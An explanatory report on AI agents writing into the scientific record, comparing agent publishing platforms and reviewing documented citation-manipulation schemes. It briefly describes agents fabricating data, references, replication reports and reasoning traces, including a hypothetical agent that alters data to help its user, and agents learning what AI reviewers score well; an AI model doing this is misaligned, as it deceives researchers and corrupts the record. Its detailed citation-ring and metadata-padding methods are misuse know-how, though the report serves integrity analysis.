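# AI agents writing into the scientific record: integrity risks, verification and rate limits

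## What is the scientific record, and what can an AI agent add to it?

The scientific record is the lasting public body of papers, data, citations, reviews, corrections and retractions on which later research relies. For most of its history, people wrote nearly all of it, but AI agents can now add to it. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as running code and submitting files, with little human direction. Agents can post papers, cite and review other work, and report attempts to repeat it. Some developers are building platforms that accept these entries directly from agents. In this report, a filing is any entry an agent makes in the record, and an operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it files.

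People who look after the scientific record worry mostly that producing work has become much easier than checking it. In *A living scientific record*, the Oxford mathematician Gubinelli (2026) observes that a plausible paper or referee report now takes almost no effort to produce, while checking a reference or finding a hidden assumption takes as long as it ever did. That is a little too strong for references, since a program can quickly check whether a cited paper exists. Gubinelli's point does hold for checking whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for, which takes longer.

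### What the record contains

Scholars do not agree on where the record ends. Eve (2022), who works on publishing technology, describes it as a decentralised network of assertions linked by citations and shared authorship, and includes in it references to works that never existed. Crossref, the non-profit that registers identifiers for a large share of the world's scholarly works, takes a similarly wide view. People used to think of the record as the journal articles and book chapters published at the end of research. Crossref's *ISR part one* adds the research inputs, the surrounding metadata and the relationships between all of these.

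This report divides the scientific record into four layers: papers, metadata, evaluations and corrections. Papers include their data and code. Metadata consists of structured facts about each paper, namely its identifier, author list, dates, funders and reference list. Evaluations are mainly reviews and citation counts, and corrections include retractions. An agent can write to every layer, and mistakes spread because software copies from one layer to build another. For example, a false entry in a reference list adds a false citation to someone's count.

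A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent string that a global lookup service turns into a working link to a paper, dataset or other object. Crossref's *Persistent identifiers in research infrastructure policy* (2026) compares it to the barcode on a supermarket product, which is not what the shopper came to buy. The useful part is the metadata behind the string, which can show who wrote and funded the work and whether anyone has corrected or retracted it. A DOI does not certify quality. The essay *The Collaborative Exoskeleton of AI Science* (2026) relays examples from a former Crossref director, including a DOI that leads to a South Park film.

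A preprint server is a public archive that posts papers before, or without, peer review. arXiv has done this since 1991 for physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields, and bioRxiv does it for biology. Volunteer moderators at arXiv check each submission's scope and scholarly form, but they do not peer-review it.

A citation index is a database of which works cite which others, and it is the source of citation counts. *The Collaborative Exoskeleton of AI Science* reports that OpenAlex, an open index, covers more than 271 million works and answers over 1.5 billion automated queries a month. OpenAlex assembles its data from sources including Crossref, PubMed (a medical database) and institutional archives, so it inherits their errors and gaps. *Open Scholarly Information Systems*, by Bast, Cabanac and colleagues, summarises a 2025 seminar of people who run such systems. Participants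 agreed that numbers alone cannot measure research quality, but admitted that hiring and grant committees keep using rankings because they are short of time.

In peer review, other researchers read a manuscript and advise an editor on whether to publish it. This review is usually text-only, meaning the reviewer does not run the code or inspect the data. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that reviewers can therefore judge whether results are plausible but not whether they are authentic. To illustrate this, they print two tables of benchmark scores, ask the reader to pick the real one, and then reveal that both are made up.

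A replication report describes an attempt to obtain an earlier result again, either from the same data and code or from new data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for consistent results across separate studies of the same question. Rerunning the original code also reproduces any bugs in it, so readers can learn little from a report of success unless they know which of the two was attempted.

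### What an attestation can establish

An attestation is an attributed and often digitally signed statement that someone did or checked something, such as "I ran this code and got this number". Software engineers already use attestations to document how they built a program. SLSA's *Software attestations* explains that the signature in that setting shows only who created the statement.

Keita and Homan extend the idea to experiments and write an attestation as a pair, *A* = (*R*, *σ*). The record *R* contains fingerprints of a computation's code, settings and output, along with hardware readings and the resulting numbers, and *σ* = Sign(Hash(*R*)) is a signature over a fingerprint of that record. If anyone changes a single character of *R*, its fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches, which anyone with the public key can check. The chance that a different record *R*\* passes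 is at most the chance of forging the signature plus the chance of finding two records with the same fingerprint, both of which are practically zero.

That guarantee is strong, but it is easy to read too much into it. A reader of an attestation may want to know who made the statement, what they did, and whether the result is true, and each question needs different evidence.

If an agent signs its own log with its own key, the signature shows that the holder of that key vouches for the log, but the agent may have made the log up. To establish what was done, Keita and Homan want a separate program to record the computation as it happens and an independent service to hold the signing key, so that the author can neither write the record nor sign it. Even then, an author with deep control of the machine can feed the recorder false readings.

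None of this establishes that a conclusion is true. Suppose an agent trains a classifier on data that accidentally include the test answers, and the classifier scores 97%. The run happened, the score is reported accurately and the signature is valid, but the conclusion is wrong. This type of error, called data leakage, is common. A survey that Keita and Homan cite found it in 294 published papers across 17 fields, and every one of those papers could have carried an honest attestation. The W3C, which sets standards for the web, makes the same distinction for digital credentials such as diplomas. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) states that verifying a credential does not imply that its claims are true.

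### One agent, five steps

Petrel is an invented agent that a two-person soil science laboratory operates. Its steps follow the design in *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) for a publishing platform with agents as authors. Dogah has built only part of the platform and reports no empirical results, but the design is specific enough to show what each filing triggers.

Petrel first needs an access key, so the laboratory registers it. The software generates a private key, which Petrel uses to sign its filings, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The registration also names the underlying model and gives the ORCID, a permanent personal identifier, of a human researcher. The platform relies on this entry to attribute work, and readers rely on it to find out whom to hold responsible, but registration doesn't establish whether Petrel is good at soil science.

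Petrel then posts a paper reporting that a cheap sensor predicts nitrogen loss from farmland about as well as a laboratory test. Other soil scientists may build on the claim, and an advisory service might recommend the sensor to farmers. Programs will also read the paper. Bast and colleagues relay a prediction that bots will be the main users of scholarly search systems by 2030. If that is roughly right, the first reader to rely on Petrel's paper may well be another agent.

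The paper cites ten works. Eight of the references are correct. One points to a real article but gives the wrong year, which a careful reader can correct. The last is a fabricated reference to a work that does not exist, so any sentence that depended on it has no support. Readers use the reference list to trace the argument back to its evidence. Citation indexes use it to add up credit, which matters to the cited authors and the committees that judge them.

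Next, Petrel reviews another group's manuscript and recommends acceptance. The editor relies on that advice right away. Later readers rely on it more loosely, since "peer reviewed" suggests to them that somebody competent checked the paper. They can't tell from that label how much Petrel checked, and Gubinelli would have reviewers state in every review what they checked.

Last comes a replication report. Petrel downloads the code and data behind a third paper, runs them, gets the published number and files a success. Researchers who are deciding whether to build on that paper will take note, and on Dogah's platform so will a formula. Each paper there has a confidence score,

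score = 0.4 × claim confidence + 0.35 × reproducibility + 0.25 × completeness of the reasoning trace,

with every term between 0 and 1. Reproducibility stands at 0.5 until somebody attempts a replication, and after that it is the weighted share of attempts that succeeded. A paper with a claim confidence of 0.8 and a complete trace therefore starts at 0.745. Petrel's success lifts it to 0.92; a reported failure would have dropped it to 0.57. The weights are meant to discount replications that stray from the original method, but with only one report on file the weight cancels out of the average. So the first agent to file moves the score as far as it can go, however loosely it followed the original. Dogah describes the 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 as defaults that still need calibration.

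### Four kinds of bad entry

Petrel's filings could damage the record in several ways, and a check that catches one may be useless against another.

Some entries are deliberately false. Petrel might report a successful replication of code it never ran. People also falsify results. In a meta-analysis that Keita and Homan cite, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once. An agent, however, might do so without its operator intending it. In *Symposium*, a design for keeping an unalterable history of agents' research, Pratt (2026) imagines an agent that knows its user's doctorate depends on a publication, finds the evidence weak, and subtly alters the data to help.

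Others are false because nobody checked them, not because anyone meant to deceive, like the tenth reference in Petrel's paper. *The Collaborative Exoskeleton of AI Science* recounts that GPTZero, a company that makes tools for detecting AI-written text, found at least one fabricated reference in about 2% of the papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The reviewers had missed all of these references. Fabricated references are the easiest bad entries to catch by machine, since a program can search for each cited work and flag any it can't find.

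An operator can also coordinate entries to inflate credit. If the soil laboratory registered twenty agents and had them cite one another, every paper might be accurate and every reference might lead to a real work. A reader who examined any single paper would see nothing wrong, because the deception is in the pattern of citations. To find it, an investigator has to know that one operator runs all twenty agents.

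Entries can also be correct but worthless in bulk. Petrel could repeat its sensor analysis for 400 districts and post 400 correct papers, which would waste everyone else's time. That number is realistic, since Pratt thinks it plausible that an agent could generate and test hundreds of hypotheses in a day. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites earlier work that compares the mass of AI-generated survey articles to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a server by sending it more requests than it can answer. Here the articles overload researchers' attention. This is probably the hardest kind of problem to write a rule against, because all 400 papers would pass a fact-check and a farmer in district 212 might want the one about that district.

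### Why permanence matters

These problems are more serious because archive operators have mostly chosen not to remove papers once they are public. Submitters can delete a paper before arXiv publicly announces it, but from then on arXiv treats it as a permanent part of the record. According to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*, withdrawing an announced paper only adds a new version that displays the reason, and the full text of earlier versions stays available. Authors also cannot make even small corrections to an announced paper without creating a new version, according to *To replace an article*.

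Other archives have similar rules. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) gives the practical reason that preprints leave traces outside the server, since they receive DOIs and are indexed by Google Scholar, Web of Science and other services. The OSF preprint service is somewhat less strict, and its guide *Withdrawing a Preprint* provides for removing the content but keeping the title and authors. Pratt builds permanence into *Symposium* from the start. Nobody can alter an entry. An author corrects one by publishing another that names the entry it replaces, and citations to the old entry stay valid as a history of what people relied on at the time.

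Keeping earlier versions available lets a researcher who built on the first version of a paper in March see in June what that version contained. If authors could quietly erase their mistakes, readers who had relied on them would have no way to tell what had changed. But keeping everything means that errors accumulate alongside their corrections, and a correction helps only the people and programs that come across it. Crossref reports that its members have updated close to 70% of the records they registered over the past decade. Updates are therefore routine, but the figure covers every kind of update and gives little indication of how many errors were fixed.

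The timing of a correction therefore matters a lot. If a moderator notices Petrel's fabricated reference before the announcement, the laboratory can fix it and no reader sees it. A day after the announcement, the laboratory has to post a second version, the first stays readable next to it, and any paper into which another agent has already copied the reference needs correcting too.

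## Which systems already let agents publish, review and replicate?

An agent like Petrel now has about a dozen places to file its work, though some are only designs. The first appeared in 2025. AgentRxiv, from March 2025, is a shared server where automated laboratories post reports for one another to read. aiXiv, from August, takes papers from both people and agents and gives them AI reviews. Most of the rest date from 2026. The systems differ mainly in how much an agent must do before its entry appears and in who or what judges its quality.

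### Archives with few checks

clawXiv, a preprint server for agents from early 2026, checks little beyond whether a paper will typeset. The user martinreviewer3, in *clawxiv-api*, sets out the procedure. An agent sends a name and a short biography and gets back a secret key, which is from then on its whole identity. To file, it sends a title, an abstract, a subject category and the paper's source in LaTeX, the typesetting language common in mathematics and physics. The server turns the source into a PDF, which takes up to a minute, and returns either a link or an error message. A paper of nonsense with balanced brackets would pass.

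The operators limit each agent to one paper every 30 minutes and each internet address to one new account a day. At that rate, Petrel could still post all 400 of its district papers in just over eight days. Revisions are a bigger problem, because an update overwrites the existing paper. Unlike arXiv, the server keeps no version history.

clawRxiv differs by one letter and requires even less. Under the instructions in circulation in June 2026, an agent needs only an unused name to register, and a title, an abstract and some text to publish. Naming a human collaborator is optional. The instructions include no way to edit or withdraw a paper, though agents can vote it up or down. They also send agents to a bare numerical address over an unencrypted connection, so anybody who can watch the traffic could copy a key and publish under that agent's name. One feature is worth copying, however. An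 author can attach a file of instructions that another agent can follow to reproduce the work, which saves the second agent from guessing at steps that a methods section leaves out.

A separate project, *ClawXiv* (2026), has almost the same name as the first. It describes a workflow in which a person and one or more AI co-authors turn a folder of drafts, code and notes into a digitally signed bundle before publishing it. The software checks that the bundle is complete, the document builds, the signature is valid and the content meets a narrow set of minimum safety requirements. The designers openly leave scientific quality to authors and readers.

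GenRxiv, which was accepting submissions in September 2026, requires the author to be a human with an ORCID. An agent may prepare the manuscript, and the site provides a plain-text guide for it, but the author must promise to have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy. The site doesn't require authors to disclose what the AI did, because it holds them equally responsible either way. The promise doesn't show how thoroughly the author checked. At the time, the founders were also asking for volunteers to help review submissions.

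### AI reviews as advice

AiraXiv is the best documented of the working services. People use it through a website, and agents use it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI programs to call outside tools (Pan, Lu and colleagues, *AiraXiv*, 2026). Agents get 13 tools. In a typical cycle, an agent uploads a PDF, submits it with a title, collects the AI reviews and any reader comments, and then posts a new version. It can repeat the cycle without a person stepping in.

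Software first screens each submission and may reject it for harmful, manipulative or biased content. An AI reviewer then runs five literature searches, keeps at most ten related papers and scores the submission on seven dimensions, including originality, soundness and clarity. A low score doesn't block a paper. Earlier versions stay visible, so readers can see what changed.

The team tested the service at a 2025 conference on AI scientists, which received 114 submissions, 82 generated by AI systems and 32 written by people. Three AI reviewers assessed each submission and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 26 of the AI-generated papers (32%) and 16 of the human ones (50%). A full set of AI reviews took about ten hours on average, and the whole conference took a month and a half instead of the usual nine months.

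The AI scores agreed moderately well with the experts' decisions. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted one had the higher AI score 78% of the time. If the experts saw those scores before deciding, some of that agreement is due to the scores influencing them. Pan and colleagues also found that revised papers tended to score higher than first versions, which they take as a sign of improving quality. But the authors were revising in response to AI reviewers, and AI reviewers also gave the higher scores, so the authors may have improved their science or just learned what scores well.

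### Getting agents to review and replicate

Reviewing and replicating are chores, and two platforms try to make agents do them.

AgentArxiv, which dates from early 2026, rewards agents for replicating results. An agent registers for a key and can then file hypotheses, experiments and results as separate entries, with milestones that show a project's progress. It can attach a run specification that tells other agents how to execute the experiment. If a result has a bounty, another agent can claim the bounty, repeat the work and collect a reward. Agents can also file structured reviews and debate one another.

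A bounty for replication is attractive because human science has never rewarded replication very well, but a lot depends on what triggers the reward. A bounty that pays only for successful replications would discourage honest reports of failure. One that pays for any completed report would let an agent earn it by copying the published number without running anything. The platform's cap of 100 requests a minute doesn't help with either problem. It allows 144,000 requests a day, which may prevent the server from being overloaded but doesn't ease the load on readers.

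MoltJournal is an experimental preprint server where agents submit, review and revise papers. Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched it in November 2026. It has no editor-in-chief, and software enforces its five rules, which Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 036*. Agents need credits to publish, and they can earn them only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate.

This is attractive because the supply of reviews grows with the supply of papers. Suppose, for illustration, that every paper needs three reviews, each review earns one credit and publishing a paper uses three. Then each agent supplies as many reviews as it uses, whether the platform has fifty agents or fifty thousand. But the bottleneck moves to whoever judges the reviews, because there are three reviews to judge for every paper.

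MoltJournal also draws its reviewers from different model families where it can, because two agents that run on the same model are likely to miss the same mistakes. Torres relays a related experience from a protein design competition, where one team had a separate agent review the other agents' work. That helped, but errors still got through because the agents shared assumptions. MoltJournal records every submission, review and decision in a public log that anyone can download, so an outsider could, for example, count how often two agents approve each other's papers without the platform's cooperation.

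### Who decides whether an entry is good?

In March 2026 a Harvard biomedical group opened ClawInstitute, which Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) describes as a research exchange where agents publish ideas and challenge one another's claims. It resembles Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, but adds laboratory software. The agents have more than 1,000 standardised tools for analysing data and running experiments, according to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*. An agent that doubts a claim can therefore check it by analysing data or running an experiment.

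Pratt's *Symposium* goes furthest in leaving judgement to its members: "Members judge; the system doesn't." Members are usually agents, and the system is intended for a single laboratory, project or company. Its software checks that names are unique, citations point to existing items and required fields are filled in, but it doesn't try to tell good science from bad.

It does enforce one unusual rule. Members can cite as evidence only what the publisher has declared to be evidence. Suppose Petrel publishes a table of sensor readings with a remark that the sensor seems to drift in wet soil, and declares only the table as evidence. Another agent can then cite the table or a single cell in it as evidence, because each piece of declared content has its own address. The agent can also mention the remark, but the software will reject an argument that uses it as evidence. Scientists already follow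 a looser version of this rule when they cite a paper for its findings and not for something in its introduction.

An agent that thinks Petrel left out something important can work around the rule by publishing its own version of the source and declaring the missing part as evidence. The second agent is then responsible for that declaration. Both versions stay in the record under their publishers' names.

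An argument in *Symposium* must also include its claim, the scope of the claim, the reasoning, the verdict and the purpose. The purpose matters because how far to trust a result depends on what someone wants to use it for. Petrel's result may be good enough to justify buying ten more sensors but not nearly good enough to change what farmers put on their fields. An author can also add a criterion, which is a result that would have counted against the claim. Most of these fields take free text, so software can confirm only that an agent wrote something. Pratt hopes that having to write something will make the agent think about it. That might work on a careless agent, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest one from filling in the fields.

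EinsteinArena sets agents open mathematical problems, each with a verifier, a leaderboard and a discussion forum. The verifier is a program that scores proposed solutions, so nobody has to judge the agents that submit them.

The kissing number problem shows why this suits some questions so well. The problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. A proposed arrangement is a list of unit vectors *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ that point from the centre to each sphere, and two of the spheres avoid overlapping exactly when *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ ≤ ½. In 11 dimensions, agents on EinsteinArena raised the best known arrangement from 593 spheres to 604 through a series of submissions, discussing the problem and borrowing from one another. The arrangement was hard to find, but a computer can quickly check it by testing all 604 × 603 / 2 = 182,106 pairs. By May 2026, agents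 there had set 12 such records, each better than any earlier solution by people or machines.

It also came out of repairs to the verifier, so people still had to judge whether the program was testing the right thing. That judgement is fairly easy for spheres, but nobody could write a complete verifier for Petrel's claim about its nitrogen sensor. A program could recompute the error rate from the data, but it couldn't establish that the fields were typical or that someone had calibrated the sensor properly. Most empirical science is like this. It probably makes sense to automate the parts that a program can settle and leave the rest to judgement, as long as readers can tell which parts were automated.

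### Identity, reputation and stakes in Traxia

Dogah combines nearly all of these ideas in Traxia and adds a reputation for each agent. An agent's identity includes a history of its underlying model and any later training. Each entry in the history contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. If the model is open, the platform can compare the declared base model with public repositories. If the model is proprietary, a named human must sign the history and loses reputation if the history proves false.

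Before the platform assigns a reviewer, it compares that agent's history with the author agent's and rules the reviewer out if the two overlap too much. This check works only if people register honest histories. Dogah concedes that an operator who invents a history with the help of a colluding attester could get past it.

Review has four stages. The author's agent first tests its paper privately against hostile agents, drawn from a pool that the author's agent can't inspect. Specialist agents then assess the methods. Next, dedicated red-team agents look for flaws in the claims, and finally a human makes the decision. Agents can also stake reputation on a paper. They lose some if its authors retract it and gain some if enough replications succeed. Citations between agents that share a researcher's ORCID count for a tenth of an ordinary citation, so researchers gain little by having their agents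 cite one another.

Traxia also has a formula for warning readers that a paper's foundations have shifted. Each event that affects a cited work has a weight *δ*: 1 for a retraction, 0.6 for a major revision, 0.2 for a minor correction and −0.1 for a successful replication. The paper's staleness is then

staleness = 1 − (1 − *δ*₁)(1 − *δ*₂)⋯(1 − *δ*ₙ),

and the platform flags the paper when this exceeds 0.3. One minor correction among Petrel's references gives 0.2 and no flag. Two give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, which triggers one. A retraction makes the result 1 whatever else has happened, even if the paper cited the retracted work only for a historical aside. The formula needs more work at the other end as well. Staleness is meant to lie between 0 and 1, but a single replication with no other events gives −0.1.

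An agent can propose its own research project, but it can't start the project until its researcher approves. If the researcher doesn't reply within 48 hours (the default), the platform shelves the proposal. This is better than treating silence as consent, as many approval systems do, although it will frustrate busy people.

### How the platforms compare

The table covers the platforms whose rules are clear enough to set side by side.

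| Platform | Who may register | What a filing costs | Check before posting | Human who answers for it | How errors get corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clawXiv | Any agent with an unused name | A 30-minute wait between papers | Required fields; the file typesets | None named | Update overwrites the old text |
| clawRxiv | Any agent with an unused name | Nothing beyond the text | Required fields | Optional | No documented route |
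| GenRxiv | People with an ORCID | A promise to have checked the work | Some volunteer review | The author | Unclear |
| AiraXiv | People, and agents with a key | Little | AI safety screening | The key's owner, in principle | New version; old ones stay |
| AgentArxiv | Agents with a key | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Reviews, debates and replications |
| MoltJournal | Agents | Credits from reviewing | Rules in software; agents review | Unclear | Revision; the log keeps the history |
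| EinsteinArena | Agents | A solution to a set problem | A verifier scores it | Unclear | Better solutions; repairs to the verifier |
| *Symposium* | Members of a small community | Written claims, scope and reasoning | Structure only | The publishing member, often an agent | New entry names the one it replaces |
| Traxia (mostly a proposal) | Agents tied to a researcher's ORCID | A full reasoning trace; later, a stake | Signature, then four stages of review | The linked researcher | New version; staleness flag |

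The systems do worst in the column on human responsibility. An agent can publish on clawXiv or clawRxiv without outsiders knowing who runs the agent, and these two archives also check papers the least. GenRxiv and Traxia make it clearest whom to contact about a bad paper.

The platforms are also at different stages. AiraXiv and EinsteinArena have produced results that outsiders can examine. GenRxiv was open in September 2026, and MoltJournal was new in November. The instructions for clawXiv and clawRxiv date from March and June, and small services like these can disappear quickly, so their servers may no longer be running. *Symposium* has working software, but Pratt's examples are synthetic and he leaves tests with real research groups to future work. Traxia has a prototype that covers identities, the format for reasoning traces and the scoring formula. Its four-stage review is in development,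 and staking is only a proposal.

Few of the developers have published figures on how many agents submit work, whether anyone reads it, or how often readers find mistakes. Even AiraXiv's figures come from a single conference, which used software from AiraXiv's developers. The fullest account of agents sharing a server comes from a research trial rather than from any of these public services. Maier summarises the trial, an alphaXiv study of 936 agents, in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026).

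### The case for building them

The builders' first complaint is that existing venues have no place for an agent's work, even when it is sound. Pan and colleagues argue that AI systems increasingly produce knowledge but have no formal route to recognition. Human experts accepted 26 AI-generated papers at the 2025 conference, which suggests that some of this work is worth publishing, at least by that conference's standard.

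A person could, however, check such a paper and submit it under their own name, which is how GenRxiv works. This suggests that ordinary venues exclude the agent as an author but not necessarily the work. Dogah answers that this hides the AI's part in the research, so readers can't find out which steps a model carried out, and nobody can trace a flaw in that model across the papers it helped to write. The argument is then more about knowing where results came from than about credit for machines, and I think that makes it much stronger.

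Another complaint is that journals tend to neglect some kinds of work. AiraXiv encourages negative results and reproducibility studies, which can stop other agents from repeating a failed search. Pratt has a similar hope for what he calls the lore of the laboratory: dead ends, preliminary findings and notes on methods that colleagues usually pass on by word of mouth. Writing this up for reuse used to take more effort than it was worth, but an agent can do it as it works.

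Dogah also argues for agents on grounds of access. In 2018 sub-Saharan Africa had 14% of the world's people and 0.7% of its researchers. By Dogah's rough estimate, a literature review that takes a researcher a week and costs $500 to $2,000 in salary would cost $2 to $20 with an agent. That estimate leaves out the time someone needs to check the result. Dogah acknowledges that agents would not reduce the cost of collecting data.

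The second argument is that human review can't keep up. Pan and colleagues cite an automated research system that generated more than 100 papers in about ten days, nearly as many as their conference received. They conclude that human moderation and outside peer review "may no longer be strictly necessary", since AI can help authors decide when to publish and readers decide what to read.

Their own trial doesn't go that far, because a human expert still decided on every paper. It shows that AI can make the first round of comments much faster. Traxia's fourth stage also needs a person for each paper, so papers will back up as soon as agents submit more than those people can read. Any platform that requires a human decision has this bottleneck. Platforms that drop the requirement, as MoltJournal largely does, have to rely on agents' reviews being good enough.

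The last argument is that structured records are easier to audit than ordinary papers. If Petrel's laboratory discovers in June that its sensor was badly calibrated, someone has to find every conclusion that depended on the readings. With ordinary papers, that means reading each one that cites the data and working out how it used them. In *Symposium*, they could search for the dataset's name and find the arguments that cite it, each with an explanation of how the readings were used.

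This helps with honest mistakes, but less with fabrication, because an agent can make up its reasoning just as it can make up a log. Dogah calls this the trace fidelity problem and admits that Traxia doesn't solve it. A false trace does give reviewers more places to find a contradiction. Solving the problem fully would probably require the systems that run the model to commit to a record of its reasoning while it works, which current systems don't offer.

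## How are citation counts manipulated, and what do agents change?

Fake citations are older than any of these platforms, and researchers have documented them in detail since at least 2010. Most of the tricks would also work for an agent like Petrel, often with less effort.

### How a citation becomes credit

A citation does little for the cited author's career until software counts it. For most journal articles, the publisher sends the reference list to Crossref when it registers the DOI. Services such as Dimensions and OpenAlex collect these lists, match each reference to a known work and add one to that work's total. Google Scholar also crawls the web and counts references in the documents it finds. Neither process checks whether a citation is justified.

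The best-known summary measure based on these totals is the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. A single paper with 5,000 citations gives an h-index of only 1, so a high h-index requires many cited papers.

A body of cited work is very easy to fake. Suppose Petrel's laboratory generates 20 papers under one author's name, and each paper cites the other 19. Every paper then has 19 citations, so the author has 20 × 19 = 380 citations and an h-index of 19. In general, *n* such papers produce *n*(*n* − 1) citations and an h-index of *n* − 1.

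If the laboratory posts the papers one at a time, each can cite only the earlier ones, which halves the total to 190 citations and reduces the h-index to 10. To get the full citation count and h-index, the author has to revise the older papers to cite the newer ones, which a server like clawXiv allows.

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed faculty at ten leading universities for *Google Scholar is manipulatable* and found that most consider citation counts when they evaluate candidates. Of those, over 60% rely mainly on Google Scholar. Only 574 of the roughly 30,000 people they contacted replied, so the exact shares may be off.

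### Documents that nobody vetted

In 2010 Cyril Labbé, of the University of Grenoble, made a fictional researcher named Ike Antkare one of the most cited scientists in the world. He explained the method in the ISSI Newsletter. Labbé adapted SCIgen, a program that generates grammatical nonsense from computer science jargon, to write 100 papers that each cited the whole set. Google Scholar would only index a paper that cited something already in its database, so he generated one more document that cited real articles and had the other 100 cite it. He then put the files on the web for Google's crawler to find.

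Antkare reached an h-index of 94, which put him 21st in a ranking of highly cited scientists. Einstein was 36th with 84.

The trick used for Antkare also works for real researchers. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues, in *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012), posted fake documents under another invented author's name, citing everything their own research group had published. Google took nearly a month to index the documents, and Delgado López-Cózar's citation count then rose from 862 to 1,297.

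Ibrahim and colleagues updated the experiment for language models. They invented a researcher who studied fake news, had ChatGPT write 20 papers for him and made the papers cite one another. They could not register him on arXiv, which requires an address at a research institution or an endorsement from an existing user. Authorea and OSF, two other preprint servers, accepted the papers after two days, and the academic network ResearchGate accepted them immediately. The invented researcher's Google Scholar profile soon showed 380 citations and an h-index of 19, the totals expected when each of 20 papers cites the other 19. Google Scholar also indexed some papers that existed only as entries in the reference lists.

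Authorea deleted the papers two weeks later, but their citations stayed on Google Scholar. An author could therefore post fake papers, wait for Google Scholar to count their citations and then delete the papers, leaving investigators very little to examine. For five real authors whose profiles looked suspicious, Ibrahim and colleagues found that 32% of the citing articles were no longer on the servers that had hosted them.

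All three experiments relied on Google Scholar counting documents that nobody had vetted. Counting only documents vetted by a journal would have stopped these schemes, but it wouldn't stop people from buying citations.

### Citations for sale

Ibrahim and colleagues also paid $300 for 50 citations to their invented researcher. The citations arrived within 40 days in five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. In two of the five, the main text didn't mention any of the works in the reference list.

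This scheme depends on citations being easy to add. A seller who has already placed a paper in a journal can add ten references for a client in a minute, and can serve several clients with the same paper. Editors rarely have reason to object to a long reference list. In an extreme case, the team found three pages of double-spaced text with more than 200 references, 167 of them to one author.

Two years later, the price was, if anything, lower. Richardson's *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (2025) describes a WhatsApp advertisement offering 100 citations for $300. Some of one apparent client's citations came from two fake journals. One article in these journals was dated 2015 but discussed ChatGPT, and another, on the design of building foundations, cited ten works of literary criticism by one author. Sellers have since become more organised. *Citation manipulation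 is on the rise* (2026), from the publishers' association ALPSP, reports packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations.

PhilPapers, a philosophy index through which Google Scholar had picked up the two journals, removed all their articles within about a week of Richardson's post. Google Scholar had earlier removed the citations of a cat that Richardson's circle had made famous as a stunt, but a year later it still counted citations they had shown were bought.

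### References that appear only in the metadata

A manipulator can inflate citation counts by adding references to a paper's metadata without changing its text. In 2022 researchers noticed an article less than two months old that had 107 citations and only 62 downloads. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues traced most of the citations to three journals from one publisher (*Sneaked references*, 2023). The references appeared only in the metadata that the publisher had sent to Crossref, not in the citing papers themselves.

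The references recorded in citation databases can differ greatly from those in the paper itself. One paper listed seven references, but its Crossref record had 47, and Dimensions showed 13, none of which were among the original seven.

The team measured the problem by subtracting the number of references in each paper from the number in its Crossref record. The surpluses came to 5,978 references, or about 9% of the 65,836 that the three journals had registered. Two scholars received 3,103 and 1,564 of the extra citations. The method is crude because it misses any false reference that replaces a real one and counts innocent mistakes, such as a list that the publisher registered twice. But duplicated lists can't explain why so many of the extra references cited the same two people.

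Crossref passes on the metadata publishers send, and the services that count citations use it without checking it against the paper. A reader can't spot a mismatch because the paper itself looks normal.

In *Detection of metadata manipulations*, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) later reported a larger case, with 80,205 sneaked references in a single journal, all to papers in that journal. One paper received 6,059 of them. The team counted sneaked references in two ways, by searching the text of each PDF for every registered reference and by comparing the last entry in the paper's reference list with the last in its Crossref record. The totals differed by less than 1%.

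They had much less success with the literature as a whole, where a simpler comparison of list lengths flagged about 4.2 million of 47 million articles, far too many to investigate. Some of the flagged articles had references in supplementary files that the software hadn't read. Intent is also hard to establish. An inactive dentistry journal had padded every paper's registered list to 155 entries with the same leftover references, most probably by accident.

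A new platform could avoid this problem more easily than Crossref can. If it receives the paper's source, as clawXiv does, it can extract the reference list itself instead of relying on one submitted separately.

### Citation farming on ResearchGate

*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation that began when one of the team found a paper online that falsely listed him or her as a co-author. That discovery led the team to five ResearchGate accounts with 2,988 papers between them. Many of the recent papers appeared to be AI-generated and had co-authors the team couldn't trace. Roughly 1,000 of the papers seemed to exist to boost citations, while the rest made the accounts look like those of real researchers.

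The team found 240 sets of papers with identical reference lists. One author had received 22 of their 27 ResearchGate citations (81%) from these sets, and a better-known author had received 224 of 436 (51%). The team had captured only about a quarter of the references, so some of the lists may differ in the part they didn't see, but shares this high are hard to explain by chance.

ResearchGate had the same weakness as Google Scholar. It let people upload papers without review and counted the references in them. The accounts could easily add citations by reusing the same reference list in paper after paper, but the repetition exposed them.

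### What agents change

Language models have already made these schemes easier to carry out. Smarsly (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics*, tested this with two papers that a colleague drafted with ChatGPT and published without external peer review. The papers cited Smarsly's work 50 and 75 times, and his Google Scholar total rose accordingly within three weeks of each upload. His h-index stayed at 27 because a new paper adds only one citation to each work it cites, so two papers can't raise an established researcher's h-index much.

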